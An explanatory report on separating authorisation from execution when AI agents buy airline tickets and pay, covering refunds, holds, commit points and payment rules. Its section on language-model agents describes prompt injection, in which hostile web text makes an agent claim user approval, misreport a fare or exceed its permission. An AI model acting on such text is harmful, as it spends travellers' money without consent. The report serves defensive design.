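# Separating authorisation from execution when AI agents buy tickets and make payments

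## What does it mean to separate authorisation from execution?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other systems on a user's behalf, such as by booking a flight or sending a payment. When an agent tries to buy a ticket, authorisation is deciding whether this particular purchase may go ahead for this particular user, and execution is carrying out the purchase by collecting the money and issuing the ticket. A system separates the two when its executing component carries out a purchase only if the authorising component has approved it, so a request from the agent is never enough by itself.

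Banks, operating systems and computer networks have separated authorisation from execution for decades. AI agents have renewed interest in this separation because the software making the request is now a language model, whose output depends on whatever text it has read, including text from strangers.

### One flight, at most 500 euros

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy one flight for at most 500 euros. Airlines already expect similar requests. *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a presentation by Hoyles from the airline trade body IATA, gives this example: "Find me somewhere warm next weekend, direct from Geneva, under CHF 500." It also cites an IATA survey of more than 10,000 travellers, 49% of whom had used AI to plan or book travel. That figure combines planning and booking, so it doesn't show how many people let an AI buy anything.

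Buying brings in more parties than searching does. The traveller is the user. The company that runs the agent is the agent provider. The selling platform is the airline, travel agency or marketplace through which the purchase goes. The card issuer is the bank that gave the traveller the card, and a payment processor carries the payment request from the seller's side to the issuer and brings back the answer. Most of them decide something, and most of them also do something:

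| Party | What it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | What the agent may buy, and for how much | Gives the instruction; in some systems also confirms the final booking |
| Agent provider | Which actions its agent may attempt | Runs the agent, which searches and proposes a purchase |
| Selling platform | Whether to accept an order from this agent | Takes the order, starts the charge, issues the ticket |
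| Card issuer | Whether to reserve the money | Holds the funds and later pays them out |
| Payment processor | Nothing about which flight to buy | Carries the payment request and the reply |

Four companies announced a live purchase of this kind on 12 November 2026. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), an agent from the company Booked AI fetched real fares from a major airline through Travelport, which connects airlines to sellers. The user looked at the flight and fare in a chat and approved that booking at that price. Mastercard's payment system for agents then let the agent start the payment with a token, a stand-in for the card number. The card number stayed in a vault run by Basis Theory, and the agent never saw it. After the payment cleared, Travelport's and the airline's systems completed the booking and issued the ticket. The purchase was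 a trial, and the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the price. One successful purchase is not enough to estimate how often this process fails.

Commercial products divide the work in a similar way. Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout* describes a service in which Mindtrip runs the conversation with the traveller, the travel-technology company Sabre supplies live seats and the booking system, and PayPal handles the checkout.

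The selling platform can also refuse the purchase. PYMNTS's *United Airlines Blocks AI Bots From Booking Flights* (2026) reports that United has barred personal AI agents from completing bookings on its systems. Even if a traveller has given an agent full permission to buy a United flight, United still decides whether to sell to an agent. Authorisation therefore seldom comes from one party alone, because a purchase needs both the traveller's permission and the seller's consent.

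### Two meanings of one word

Payment staff and security engineers use "authorisation" to mean different things. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Glossary* gives both meanings in one entry. In access control, authorisation is the granting of rights to a user, program or process. In a card transaction, it is a process that ends when the merchant receives a response such as an approval or a decline. Other glossaries give only one meaning. The *Glossary of Payment Card Industry Terms* from the bank TD, for example, defines authorisation as approval by or on behalf of the card issuer.

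From here on, "authorisation" by itself means the decision that a particular action may be taken for a particular user. The card issuer's approval is called "funds authorisation". The reference entry *Authorization and Authorization Code* explains that, with this approval, the issuing bank immediately deducts the amount from the cardholder's credit limit and holds it until the merchant receives it.

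Authorisation and execution can each occur without the other. If the agent finds a flight for 480 euros but the traveller's card has only 300 euros of credit left, the issuer declines the purchase even though the traveller's instruction covers it. Card declines are fairly common among human buyers too. A quarter of the passengers in the survey that Hoyles presents reported a recent one when buying an airline ticket.

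The opposite case does more damage. Suppose the traveller sets a limit of 500 euros and the agent picks a flight for 620. The card has plenty of credit, and the issuer approves the payment because an ordinary card request doesn't include the traveller's limit. Someone in payments would call this purchase "authorised", but a security engineer would not, so an investigator who found that word in a log would learn very little without knowing which of them wrote it. In the November trial, Mastercard tried to prevent such purchases by tying the user's approval to the transaction, so that a payment would proceed only if it matched the approval. According to FinWave Japan, any later purchase also needs a fresh approval from the cardholder.

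### The commit point and the merchant of record

Neither kind of approval makes a purchase on its own. The commit point is the last moment at which the system can still hold the action back. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on choosing safe actions for language-model agents, defines committing an action as passing it to the executor, and notes that an effect such as a transfer cannot be withdrawn once executed. If the system catches a mistake before the commit point, it can refuse the request, but a mistake found later needs a refund, which is a new transaction that has its own rules and can itself go wrong. Finding the commit point in a ticket purchase takes some care because the purchase has several stages that do not all become final together.

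The request also has to be precise before that moment. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, part of a series presented by the consultancy Cognizant, quotes Cognizant's Nambi Palanivelu as saying that an AI can reason and recommend but "the system of record has to commit". The system of record is the database whose entry counts as the booking. An agent can work for a long time with a vague request, but a booking needs a date, a fare and a set of conditions. A request to book "within company policy" leaves open whose policy applies. Somebody has to settle that before the entry is made, and the authorisation has to cover the settled version.

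The merchant of record is the business that charges the customer and that the card network treats as the seller. For airfare, the eCFR's *Unfair and deceptive practices of ticket agents*, a US federal rule as it stood in August 2026, defines the merchant of record as the entity responsible for processing the consumer's payment, as shown on the card statement. This can be either the airline or the ticket agent (the legal term for a seller such as a travel agency, unrelated to AI agents). If the ticket agent is the merchant of record, it must promptly refund the fare when the airline cancels the flight and the passenger chooses not to travel and requests a refund.

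Some duties, however, fall on a company other than the one named on the statement. Under guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), if a ticket agent took the payment for an extra service and the airline then failed to provide it, the airline that operated the flight owes the refund. In the Travelport trial the airline remained the merchant throughout, which shows that an agent provider can handle the whole conversation with a customer without becoming the seller.

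### The older security ideas

Most of the ideas behind this separation are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for keeping unauthorised users out of shared computers, two of which matter most here.

Separation of privilege is the idea that a lock needing two keys is stronger than a lock needing one. The designer can give the keys to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the point to Roger Needham in 1973 and cite bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. In the flight example, an agent that has been tricked holds only one key, so it can't complete the purchase without the other.

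Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result is wrong if the authority changes and nobody updates it. Suppose the traveller approves a flight at ten o'clock and changes her mind at five past. A platform that relies on the stored approval without checking again will still buy the ticket at ten past.

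A third principle, fail-safe defaults, supports both. A system should refuse access unless permission has been explicitly granted. A faulty rule then tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty rule in a system that lists only what is forbidden tends to let through something it should have blocked, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings, but the airline might not let the clerk print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. As the example shows, the paper's principles concern access to stored information, whereas buying a ticket changes things outside the computer. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Still, the reasoning behind the second key applies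 well enough to purchases, and arguably matters more when nobody can reverse the action.

Network engineers later gave the two functions names that are still in use. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, were dealing with routers that reserve capacity for some traffic ahead of other traffic. They called the place where the system makes a policy decision the policy decision point, and the place where it applies the decision the policy enforcement point. The exchange between them is short:

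1. A request reaches the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point puts the relevant facts into a query and sends it to the decision point.
3. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer.
4. The enforcement point accepts or denies the request accordingly.

Two details in the framework apply directly to purchases. The enforcement point must consult the decision point even when a request arrives without policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape control by leaving that information out. A request can also satisfy every policy and still fail because the router has no spare capacity, and that failure must be reported to the decision point. Similarly, a flight purchase can be approved and still fail because the last seat has just been sold. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, still defines the two points in essentially these terms.

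In the flight example, the authorising component is the decision point. The enforcement point is best thought of as a gate at the front of the executing component, which checks for a valid decision before the card is charged and the ticket issued. Without that gate, even an excellent decision point cannot prevent an unauthorised purchase.

### Two functions, possibly one company

One company can handle both authorisation and execution, because the separation is between functions. Yavatkar and colleagues say that the decision point may sit on the same network node as the enforcement point. They expected rules common to a whole network to be kept on a central server, while rules that depended on fast-changing local conditions might work better on the router itself. An airline can likewise run an authorising component and an executing component in the same data centre. The test of separation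 is whether the executing component does not act when the decision is missing.

Adding parties does not guarantee separation. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary banks that owe a client compensation. In the first, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay the client. In the second, the case handler can pay directly. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve one. The second and third banks can both pay the client, but the second needs one participant to do it and the third needs two. The payment is distinct from the request and the approval, and has happened only when the money is in the client's account.

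Chen and colleagues therefore base their measure on the smallest group of participants, human or software, that can bring about each outcome. Adding an agent that can bring about the outcome alone gives another participant the same power, which they call replication, while adding one whose consent becomes necessary increases separation. For example, if a second AI double-checks fares for our traveller but can also use the saved card, it adds another way to spend the money, even though it looks like a safeguard.

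The measure was also applied to real coding agents, over 599 possible outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored credentials. OpenAI's Codex could bring about 597 of them in the modes that require approval and all 599 in its Full Access mode, so removing the approval step barely changed what the system could do. But the share of outcomes that the AI could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. The outcomes didn't include buying a plane ticket, but there too, a list of what a system can do doesn't show whether anyone else has to agree.

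### Why language-model agents make it pressing

When a person buys a flight on a website, clicking "Pay" both requests the payment and authorises it. That mostly works because the person clicking is usually the person whose money it is. With an agent, the request comes from a model rather than from the person paying. The model produces text, and in a typical agent the surrounding software runs some of that text as structured commands. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes this as collapsing the distinction between proposing an action and authorising it, which conventional security treats as fundamental. An attacker then doesn't need to steal a password, because hostile text on a web page can redirect an agent that already has permission to act. If the sentence "the user has approved this fare" counts as approval, the attacker only has to get the model to write it.

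Fatmi (2026) observes in *Faramesh* that identity systems govern who may act but do not settle whether a specific action should run. An agent logged in to the traveller's airline account passes the same identity check whether it is buying a 480-euro flight or a 4,800-euro one.

The usual remedy is to let the model propose and have something else decide. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the model must choose from a finite list of action types and fill in the parameters. A checker that is not a language model then computes a function

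σ(action, parameters, context) → {allow, deny}

where the context includes the user's identity and the scope of the session. For the traveller, the action is "buy flight", the parameters include the fare, and σ returns "allow" only if the fare is at most 500 euros and the agent has not yet bought a flight under this instruction. The function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same answer, and it sits outside the model, so there is nobody for persuasive text to persuade. The paper's theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies.

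The guarantee covers only what gets executed. The model can still propose something foolish, so a 480-euro flight to the wrong city will pass a check that covers only the price. The guarantee also depends on where the parameters come from. If the model reports the fare, a deceived model can write 480 when the airline will charge 620, and σ will approve the wrong number. *PROVISO* addresses part of this problem with a useful rule that outside information may supply values but may not change the objective. For example, a fare page can supply the ticket price but cannot raise the traveller's limit.

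The component that executes an action must also check that it was authorised. Fatmi built a prototype in which the executor accepts only a signed permission tied to one exact action. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without that permission succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a new action. The median decision took about 2 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit the check. However, Fatmi tested only this prototype, on a single workstation, and one reported figure seems inconsistent with these results. "Coverage" was 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, which by the paper's own definition would mean that about 13 in every 10,000 attempts did execute without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected probes, but that does not explain why any of them would have run.

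## At what point can a ticket purchase or payment no longer be undone?

A flight purchase has two commit points, one for the ticket and one for the money, which may come at different times. The ticket is committed when the airline issues it, and the money is committed when the seller collects it from the card or, with an instant bank transfer, when the payer's bank sends it. The options after that depend on the fare and the payment method.

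### Before the airline issues the ticket

Suppose the agent has found a flight for 480 euros, within the traveller's limit of 500. At first this is only an offer, and the agent can drop it at no cost.

The next stage is a reservation, which sets a seat aside and carries a ticketing time limit, the deadline for issuing a ticket. Under Lufthansa Group's *Booking & Ticketing Policy* (2026), which sets rules for travel agencies, automated systems cancel a reservation that has no ticket by then, and the airlines do not reinstate it. The traveller can give up the seat before the deadline, and the airline may bring the deadline forward.

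Reserving a seat does not always fix its price. On Lufthansa Group flights, a fare stored in the reservation system but not yet ticketed can still change. Duffel is a company whose software connects sellers to airlines. In an example from its documentation, *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, the price guarantee ends on 1 June but the airline keeps the seat until 20 June, so the price could change during those 19 days. Some offers have no price guarantee.

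Funds authorisation puts a similar hold on the traveller's money. According to a Visa guide (2024) written mainly for purchases whose final amount is still open, the merchant must release the whole amount within 24 hours of learning that the sale has fallen through. Visa also charges a fee for approvals that the merchant neither collects nor reverses. If the merchant does nothing, the hold lapses after 3 to 30 days depending on the bank, most commonly seven, according to Nets' *How long does an online transaction remain authorized?* (2025).

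The merchant also has limited time to collect the payment. *Visa update new authorization processing timeframes*, from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists a limit of ten calendar days for most online purchases, while Nets promises its merchants only seven. The traveller loses no money during a hold, but she can't spend the held amount. If the agent fails at one seller and tries another, she may have 960 euros of credit on hold for a single 480-euro flight.

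### After the airline issues the ticket

Issuing a ticket fixes both the fare and the refund conditions. Lufthansa Group applies the refund conditions that were in force on the issue date. On some long-haul routes, Lufthansa Group (2026) largely reversed changes to refund fees that it had made that spring. If the conditions change between reservation and ticketing, the traveller can end up with different refund terms from the ones she saw when she approved the flight.

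Cancelling a purchase is usually cheapest soon after it is made. Voiding cancels a newly issued document as though the sale had never happened. Lufthansa Group allows documents for extras such as bags to be voided only on the day of issue. According to its *Grace Period Refunds Factsheet* (2024), a travel agency can refund a wholly unused ticket, whatever the fare conditions, until 23:59 on the day after issue, provided the flight has not left. The airline keeps certain surcharges, except on some US routes.

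After the grace period ends, the fare conditions determine whether the purchase can still be undone. The table applies the July 2026 fees in Lufthansa Group's *Our European fares* to two 480-euro tickets.

| What the traveller wants | Economy Flex (refundable) | Economy Light (non-refundable) |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | 330 euros, after a 150-euro fee | No refund |
| A different flight | No fee, but any difference in fare | 100-euro fee, plus any difference in fare |

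A third fare, Economy Basic, allows neither refunds nor changes, and Lufthansa Group aims it at price-conscious travellers. An agent that looks only for the lowest price will therefore tend to pick the tickets that are hardest to reverse, and a spending limit such as "at most 500 euros" does not prevent this.

Some mistakes fall outside these terms. Lufthansa Group lets an agency correct up to two letters of a name, or add a missing middle name, but not replace one passenger with another. If the AI agent mistakenly books the ticket in the name of the traveller's sister, somebody has to cancel the reservation and buy a new ticket at the current fare. The fare rules determine how much of the old ticket's value can be recovered.

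Collection turns the hold on the card into a payment. Some systems collect payment before ticketing and others after, and a failure between the two steps can leave the traveller charged without a ticket. After collection, the seller can return the money only through a refund, which under Lufthansa Group's rules must go to the card used for the purchase.

### One purchase, several records

It is hard to tell whether a purchase has been undone, because no single record contains all of it. Hoyles lists separate airline records for the reservation, ticket, paid extras, payment, seat inventory and accounts. In his example, two people flying from Geneva to New York and back through Frankfurt, with paid seats on all four flights, receive 11 references. One reservation, two tickets and eight seat documents would make 11.

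These records can disagree whenever somebody updates one and not another. Lufthansa Group's rules cover several such cases:

- An agency voids a ticket but leaves the reservation active, so the airline keeps a seat for someone who has no ticket.
- An agency moves a passenger to another flight in the reservation but doesn't update the ticket.
- A passenger flies on a ticket that the agency has voided or refunded.

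An AI agent that sees a reservation marked "cancelled" can't conclude that a refund is on its way. The accounts between airline and travel agency stay open longest. Lufthansa Group can bill an agency for a wrongly calculated fare through the industry's settlement system until nine months after the last travel date.

Changing a booking creates more opportunities for its records to disagree. According to Hoyles, when a passenger asks to fly tomorrow instead, the airline has to change the flight, change the seat and bag, recalculate the price, and collect or refund the difference. IATA's remedy is the Order, a single record that replaces the separate reservation, ticket and extras. Finnair, Pegasus Airlines, Riyadh Air and Saudia already have live Orders, and IATA expects about ten airlines to have them in 2027. Full implementation typically takes three to five years. Even then, the passenger's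 bank will still keep its own record of the hold on her card, so an Order reduces the number of records that can disagree but still leaves more than one.

### Payments that can and cannot be taken back

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, from the payments newsletter fintechpov, measures it by how likely recovery is, how long it takes and how much it costs. By these measures, card payments are relatively easy to reverse, bank wires are harder, and most confirmed blockchain payments are very hard.

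The difference comes partly from who moves the money. IATA's *Airline Payment Framework Annex Pack* (2026) distinguishes pull payments, which the customer permits the seller to collect, from push payments, which the customer tells a bank to send. Cards are the main pull method, and they expose the airline to chargebacks, in which the card issuer takes the money back after the cardholder disputes the charge.

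Card disputes have generous time limits. When an insolvent merchant never delivered a service, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021) allows a dispute for 120 days from the last date the cardholder expected the service, up to 540 days after the transaction. Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* also gives 120 days as the general maximum. For a flight 300 days after purchase, the 2021 rule would allow a dispute until about day 420. But that rule covers services that were never delivered, so it offers little to a traveller with a ticket to the wrong city if the airline is ready to provide the flight as ordered.

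IATA says that funds sent by instant bank transfer move "immediately and irrevocably". In SEPA, the euro payments area, the payer's bank can request the recall of an instant transfer. Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software, lists three reasons for such a request: a duplicate payment, a technical problem or fraud. The list does not include an agent's honest mistake about the date. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Inter-PSP IGs 2025 Version 1.0* (2025) includes a message for checking the status of a recall request, which suggests that banks sometimes wait for an answer.

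Transfers of stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, are typically final once the blockchain confirms them. In an example from fintechpov, an agent sends a payout to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulation of the transfer succeeds, but the recipient cannot access the money. IATA considers stablecoins of limited operational relevance to most airlines for now.

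A payment can become final as soon as the funds are authorised. EasyPay, a prepaid wallet that IATA runs for travel agencies, blocks the agency's money at that step, with no right to a chargeback afterwards. This protects the airline and makes the payment's commit point earlier than it would be with a card. A designer who adds a payment method therefore has to work out again when the last safe moment for a check is.

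### A refund is a new transaction

Cancelling a reservation before ticketing undoes it, since the seat goes back on sale and the seller has collected nothing. A refund instead leaves the original sale in the records and adds a second transaction that compensates for it, perhaps only in part.

Suppose the agent buys an Economy Flex ticket for the wrong day, the traveller notices a week later, and the right flight now costs 540 euros. If she takes the refund and buys again, she pays the 150-euro fee plus the new fare, 690 euros in all. If she rebooks, she pays only the 60-euro fare difference, for a total of 540. With an Economy Light ticket, rebooking would bring the total to 640. All three totals exceed her limit of 500 euros, so the original instruction doesn't cover the correction, and the agent needs a separate authorisation to make it.

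An agency that sends a refund request to Lufthansa Group must first cancel the flights in the reservation, so the traveller gives up her seat before the money comes back. If the refund is smaller than expected, someone else may already have the seat. Duffel's *Using Airline Credits* describes cancellations that produce a credit in the passenger's name with an expiry date, instead of money. Such a credit is of little use to someone who doesn't plan to fly that airline again.

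### Hold first, commit later

Because compensation is so uneven, it makes sense to do as much as possible before anything becomes final. Many trades already work this way. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes a common pattern of four operations: hold, commit, cancel and refund. The seller sets aside the seat, goods or appointment for a limited time, then either commits to the sale and gives the buyer a reference number, or cancels and releases the hold. If the buyer wants a refund after the seller has committed, the amount depends on the seller's rules.

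| Trade | Hold | Commit | Refund depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Reservation with a time limit | Ticket issue | Fare rules |
| Online shop | Reserved stock | Confirmed shipment | Returns policy |
| Appointment | Tentative slot | Confirmation or completed visit | Length of notice |
| Business invoice | Issued invoice | Accepted goods or services | Credit note or dispute |
| Freelance work | Open task with money set aside | Accepted work | Arbiter or partial acceptance |

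The pattern fits seats, stock and appointments well. It fits invoices rather loosely, since the goods have often arrived before anyone pays, as Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim that almost every online seller has such a system, but they support this with examples, not a survey. Coverage is wide in air travel, where Duffel has announced support for holding orders and paying later across more than 200 airlines (*Hold Order & Pay Later Support Expanded Across 200+ Airlines*), but it tells developers to check each offer because some require immediate payment.

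The protocol itself is a design for buying things with stablecoins. It adds a hold on the money to the seller's hold on the goods:

1. A piece of software called the connector asks the airline to hold a seat and learns when that hold expires.
2. The seller's side issues a signed offer that fixes the price and the deadlines.
3. The buyer's agent signs, and the stablecoins move into escrow, where a blockchain contract holds them.
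4. The connector tells the airline to issue the ticket.
5. The operator, the company that runs the protocol, collects the money for the seller. If the airline can't issue the ticket, the operator returns the money, and if the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim it after a deadline.

The difficulty is that the seat and the money are on separate clocks. If the money's hold ends too early, the airline could issue a ticket against funds that the buyer is about to take back. Mohammadkhani and colleagues prevent this by putting a third deadline ahead of the other two:

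t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

Here t_e is when the airline's hold expires, t_h is when the buyer can reclaim the money, and t_issue is the latest time at which the connector may order the ticket. δ allows for differences between clocks, and M is the time needed to collect the money safely. In the reference design, δ is 30 seconds and M is expected to stay under five minutes. If the airline's hold ends at 18:00:00, the hold on the money must end by 17:59:30. If M is five minutes, the connector must then refuse to order a ticket from 17:54:30 onwards, even though the airline is still holding the seat.

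If collection takes longer than M, the airline may have issued a ticket even though the buyer has the money back. The operator bears that loss. The design also relies on the reports from the airline's system being true. The connector signs a receipt for the ticket, but the signature proves only that the connector made the statement, so the buyer gets a period, for example 24 hours, to challenge it. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured a working deployment.

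### Why holds suit authorisation, and what they cost

Without a hold, an approver must either approve a fare that may disappear or review a purchase that has already happened. A hold reserves a seat for a specific flight, date and passenger before purchase, so the approver can review the actual booking and decline it at little or no cost to the traveller. Duffel gives the example of a business traveller who needs a manager's approval. When an AI agent makes the booking, the authorising component can use the hold period to compare the booking with the 500-euro limit and, if necessary, ask the traveller.

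The check has to cover the price at the moment of payment, though. If the fare rises from 480 to 520 euros during the hold, Duffel rejects a payment of 480 with an error, as it does if the schedule has changed. According to its documentation, the developer should then fetch the latest price. Software that automatically pays the new price of 520 exceeds the traveller's limit, so it needs to send that price back to the authorising component before paying.

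fintechpov recommends a small reversible step before any irreversible one, such as a tiny test transfer ahead of a large payout. Nobody can buy a tenth of an airline seat, so for tickets a hold is the natural version of that step. It has the weakness that fintechpov sees in all such tests, which is that a test can succeed when the real action would be a mistake. A hold confirms that the seat exists, but a seat to the wrong city exists too.

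Holding a seat protects the buyer but stops the seller from selling it to anyone else. Lufthansa Group may cancel a booking request that an agency leaves unfinished for more than 40 minutes. It also forbids duplicate bookings for the same passenger and forbids cancelling and rebooking the same reservation, which would otherwise be an easy way to renew an expiring hold. Online agencies may cancel at most 50% of the flight segments they book. An agent that held three direct flights and bought one would cancel two-thirds of its segments and break the rule on duplicates.

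Lufthansa Group charges 150 euros per passenger and journey for seat blocking in European economy class and up to 1,000 euros in long-haul first class, or the value of the lost revenue. It bills the agency that issued the ticket, even if a sub-agent made the booking.

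## Why would the platform that authorises an agent's purchase also keep ticketing and payment?

The selling platform would keep ticketing and payment mainly because it knows what is still for sale and at what price, so it can approve and complete a purchase before either changes. Platforms also want to keep card numbers away from agents and avoid losing customers to an intermediary. In addition, ticketing requires accreditation, and whoever charges the customer has to handle refunds. Several of these reasons would be satisfied just as well if another company took the payment, and keeping customers away from intermediaries serves the platform more than the traveller.

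### Only the seller knows whether the seat is still there

An agent often works from a copy of the seller's data. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of rules OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed for buying through an AI assistant, merchants send OpenAI a feed of their products and prices. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Key concepts*, merchants can update this feed as often as every 15 minutes. A ten-minute delay rarely matters when someone is buying a coffee mug, but the last seat on a flight can sell in that time.

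Such copies have already caused trouble. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, from the market research firm Forrester, describes AI assistants that had access to what a shop's website offered but not to which stock the shop planned to sell through the assistant. Some showed items that were out of stock, and others offered exclusive products that the shop never meant to sell that way.

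A traveller's permission doesn't establish that a seat is available. A mandate, which is a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay, can be genuine, unexpired and worded for exactly the right flight when that flight is already full. Two travellers can even hold valid mandates for the same last seat, and reading both mandates wouldn't reveal the conflict, which shows up only in the airline's inventory.

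In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) work through this problem in a design study of purchases between businesses. In their scenario, an airline has to find hotel rooms for passengers whose flight was disrupted. No single hotel can take them all, so the airline's agent negotiates with three competing hotels at once. For each deal, the hotel makes an offer, the airline accepts it, and the hotel confirms.

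The study separates three facts that a chat between two agents can easily blur: the terms the agents chose, the authority each organisation gave its agent, and the money and rooms behind the deal. As Eberhardt and Habiba put it, "Neither permission nor a signed message establishes that funds or rooms remain available." That takes a ledger, and each side keeps its own. Before the airline accepts an offer *o*, its system checks that

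C + ΣE(r) + E(o) ≤ B

where B is the budget, C is the money already committed, ΣE(r) is the most that all accepted but unconfirmed offers could cost, and E(o) is the most that the new offer could cost. Suppose the budget is 10,000 euros, of which the airline has committed 4,000 and set aside 3,500 for offers awaiting confirmation. A new offer that could cost 3,000 would bring the total to 10,500, so the system refuses it, even if the agent has permission to accept offers of that size.

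The hotel makes a similar check for each type of room:

A + q ≤ I

Here A is the number of rooms already allocated, q is the number in the offer, and I is the total. A hotel with 60 double rooms, 45 of them taken, can't confirm a block of 20.

These checks have to use the record that determines which rooms can be sold. If the hotel's website can sell rooms without going through the system that deals with agents, and that system relies on a separate database, it will sooner or later approve the purchase of a room that somebody else has bought. Airlines have the same problem because they sell seats through their websites, travel agencies and other airlines at the same time. A payment company or an agent provider sees only its own share of those sales, so it can't make the check for the airline.

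This is a strong argument for letting the airline confirm the seat and the fare, but a weaker one for letting it collect the money. In the hotel example, the design works with the buyer's funds staying in the buyer's ledger and the rooms in the seller's. Travel agencies have long charged customers' cards themselves while relying on the airline to confirm whether a seat is available.

Eberhardt and Habiba report no deployment of their system, Talea, which stores signed messages between agents on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. So far, one operator has run Talea's messaging part as a sandbox. The ledger checks exist only as a specification. In small formal models, they behaved as specified and failed when Eberhardt and Habiba removed selected controls, but these results don't show how the checks would work with a real airline and three real hotels.

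They had also hoped that a record shared by all the parties would make it easier to reconstruct who agreed to what. But the hotels are competitors and may not see each other's terms, so the shared record split into three private exchanges that only the airline could connect. A signed confirmation also does not prove that the rooms exist, since a dishonest hotel can sign for rooms it never set aside. The seller's ledger is the best evidence that real rooms back the confirmation, but the buyer still has to trust the seller to keep it honestly.

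### Checking permission and acting in one step

If one company checks the traveller's permission and another carries out the purchase, the fare may rise or the traveller may change her mind between the two steps. A platform that does both can check immediately before it charges the card, which leaves very little time for such changes.

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, adds a reason that has to do with hijacked agents. He recommends that a service make three checks on every consequential request:

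- who sent it, by verifying the signature of the company that runs the agent
- whether the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid
- whether the action is within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible

A hijacked agent, unlike a well-behaved one, won't stay within its permission. The third check helps even when the first two are impossible, as with agents that work inside the customer's own browser and look exactly like the customer. An airline that can't tell who is clicking can still require a fresh confirmation before it issues a non-refundable ticket, but only because it controls the issuing.

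Sellers also have a simpler reason to want control of payment. In the survey that Hoyles presents, almost one in four passengers whose card was declined bought their travel elsewhere or gave up. An airline that runs its own checkout can immediately offer a passenger whose card is declined another way to pay.

None of this strictly requires a single company. In the Travelport trial, a Mastercard tool called Verifiable Intent compared the payment with the traveller's approval, and the airline issued the ticket. Splitting the work this way adds messages, any of which could arrive late, but the company making the sale isn't the only one checking whether the customer agreed to it.

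### Card numbers, accreditation and refunds

An agent that never holds a card number can't leak it or be tricked into typing it on a fraudulent website. This is a good reason to use tokens, but it does little to determine who should take the payment. In the Travelport trial, the card number sat in a vault run by Basis Theory, not by the airline or the agent provider. In OpenAI's arrangement, ChatGPT collects the user's payment details and passes them to the merchant's payment provider, which returns a token for the merchant to charge. The seller makes the charge in both arrangements, but only the first keeps the card number from the agent.

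Accreditation explains more about who can issue tickets today. A travel agency generally needs accreditation from IATA, or from the Airlines Reporting Corporation in the United States, to issue tickets through the industry's shared settlement systems. To get it, the agency must show that it can pay airlines for the tickets it sells. A young software company will usually find it easier to have another company issue its tickets.

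But the airline doesn't have to issue the ticket itself. Accredited agencies have issued airline tickets for decades, and an agent provider could become one or hire one. It would then take on obligations such as paying Lufthansa Group's charges for blocking seats. Accreditation is a reasonable barrier to entry, but it doesn't follow that the party that approves a purchase must also issue the ticket.

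The US rule on airfare makes the merchant of record responsible for paying refunds, which gives it a reason to want control of the sale. Mills notes that mishandling refunds can lead to significant regulatory penalties. He also reports that Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, regards delayed and rerouted flights as the hardest part of managing trips with AI. An airline that will have to sort out a cancelled trip has good reason to want a clear record of what it sold, to whom and on what terms.

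This is a partly circular argument for keeping payment with the airline, though. The airline owes the refund because it took the payment, and an agency that took the payment would owe it instead. The rule is a reason for one company to handle both payments and refunds, but it doesn't determine which company. Who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing is a separate question.

### Instant Checkout left the sale with the merchant

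OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It looked as though OpenAI had become a shop. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, however, the merchant did nearly all of the work that makes a purchase real:

1. ChatGPT collected the buyer's details, delivery choice and payment information.
2. It called the merchant's system to open a checkout session, or to update one.
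3. The merchant validated the order and worked out the delivery options and sales tax.
4. OpenAI requested a one-time payment token from the merchant's payment provider and passed it to the merchant.
5. The merchant assessed the risk of fraud, accepted or declined the order, and charged the buyer through its usual payment processor.
6. ChatGPT showed the buyer the result.

The token had an expiry time and a maximum amount, which OpenAI set according to what the buyer had selected. If our traveller had been able to buy her flight this way, the maximum would have reflected the 480-euro ticket on her screen, not her general limit of 500 euros. A merchant's charge of 620 euros would have exceeded that maximum.

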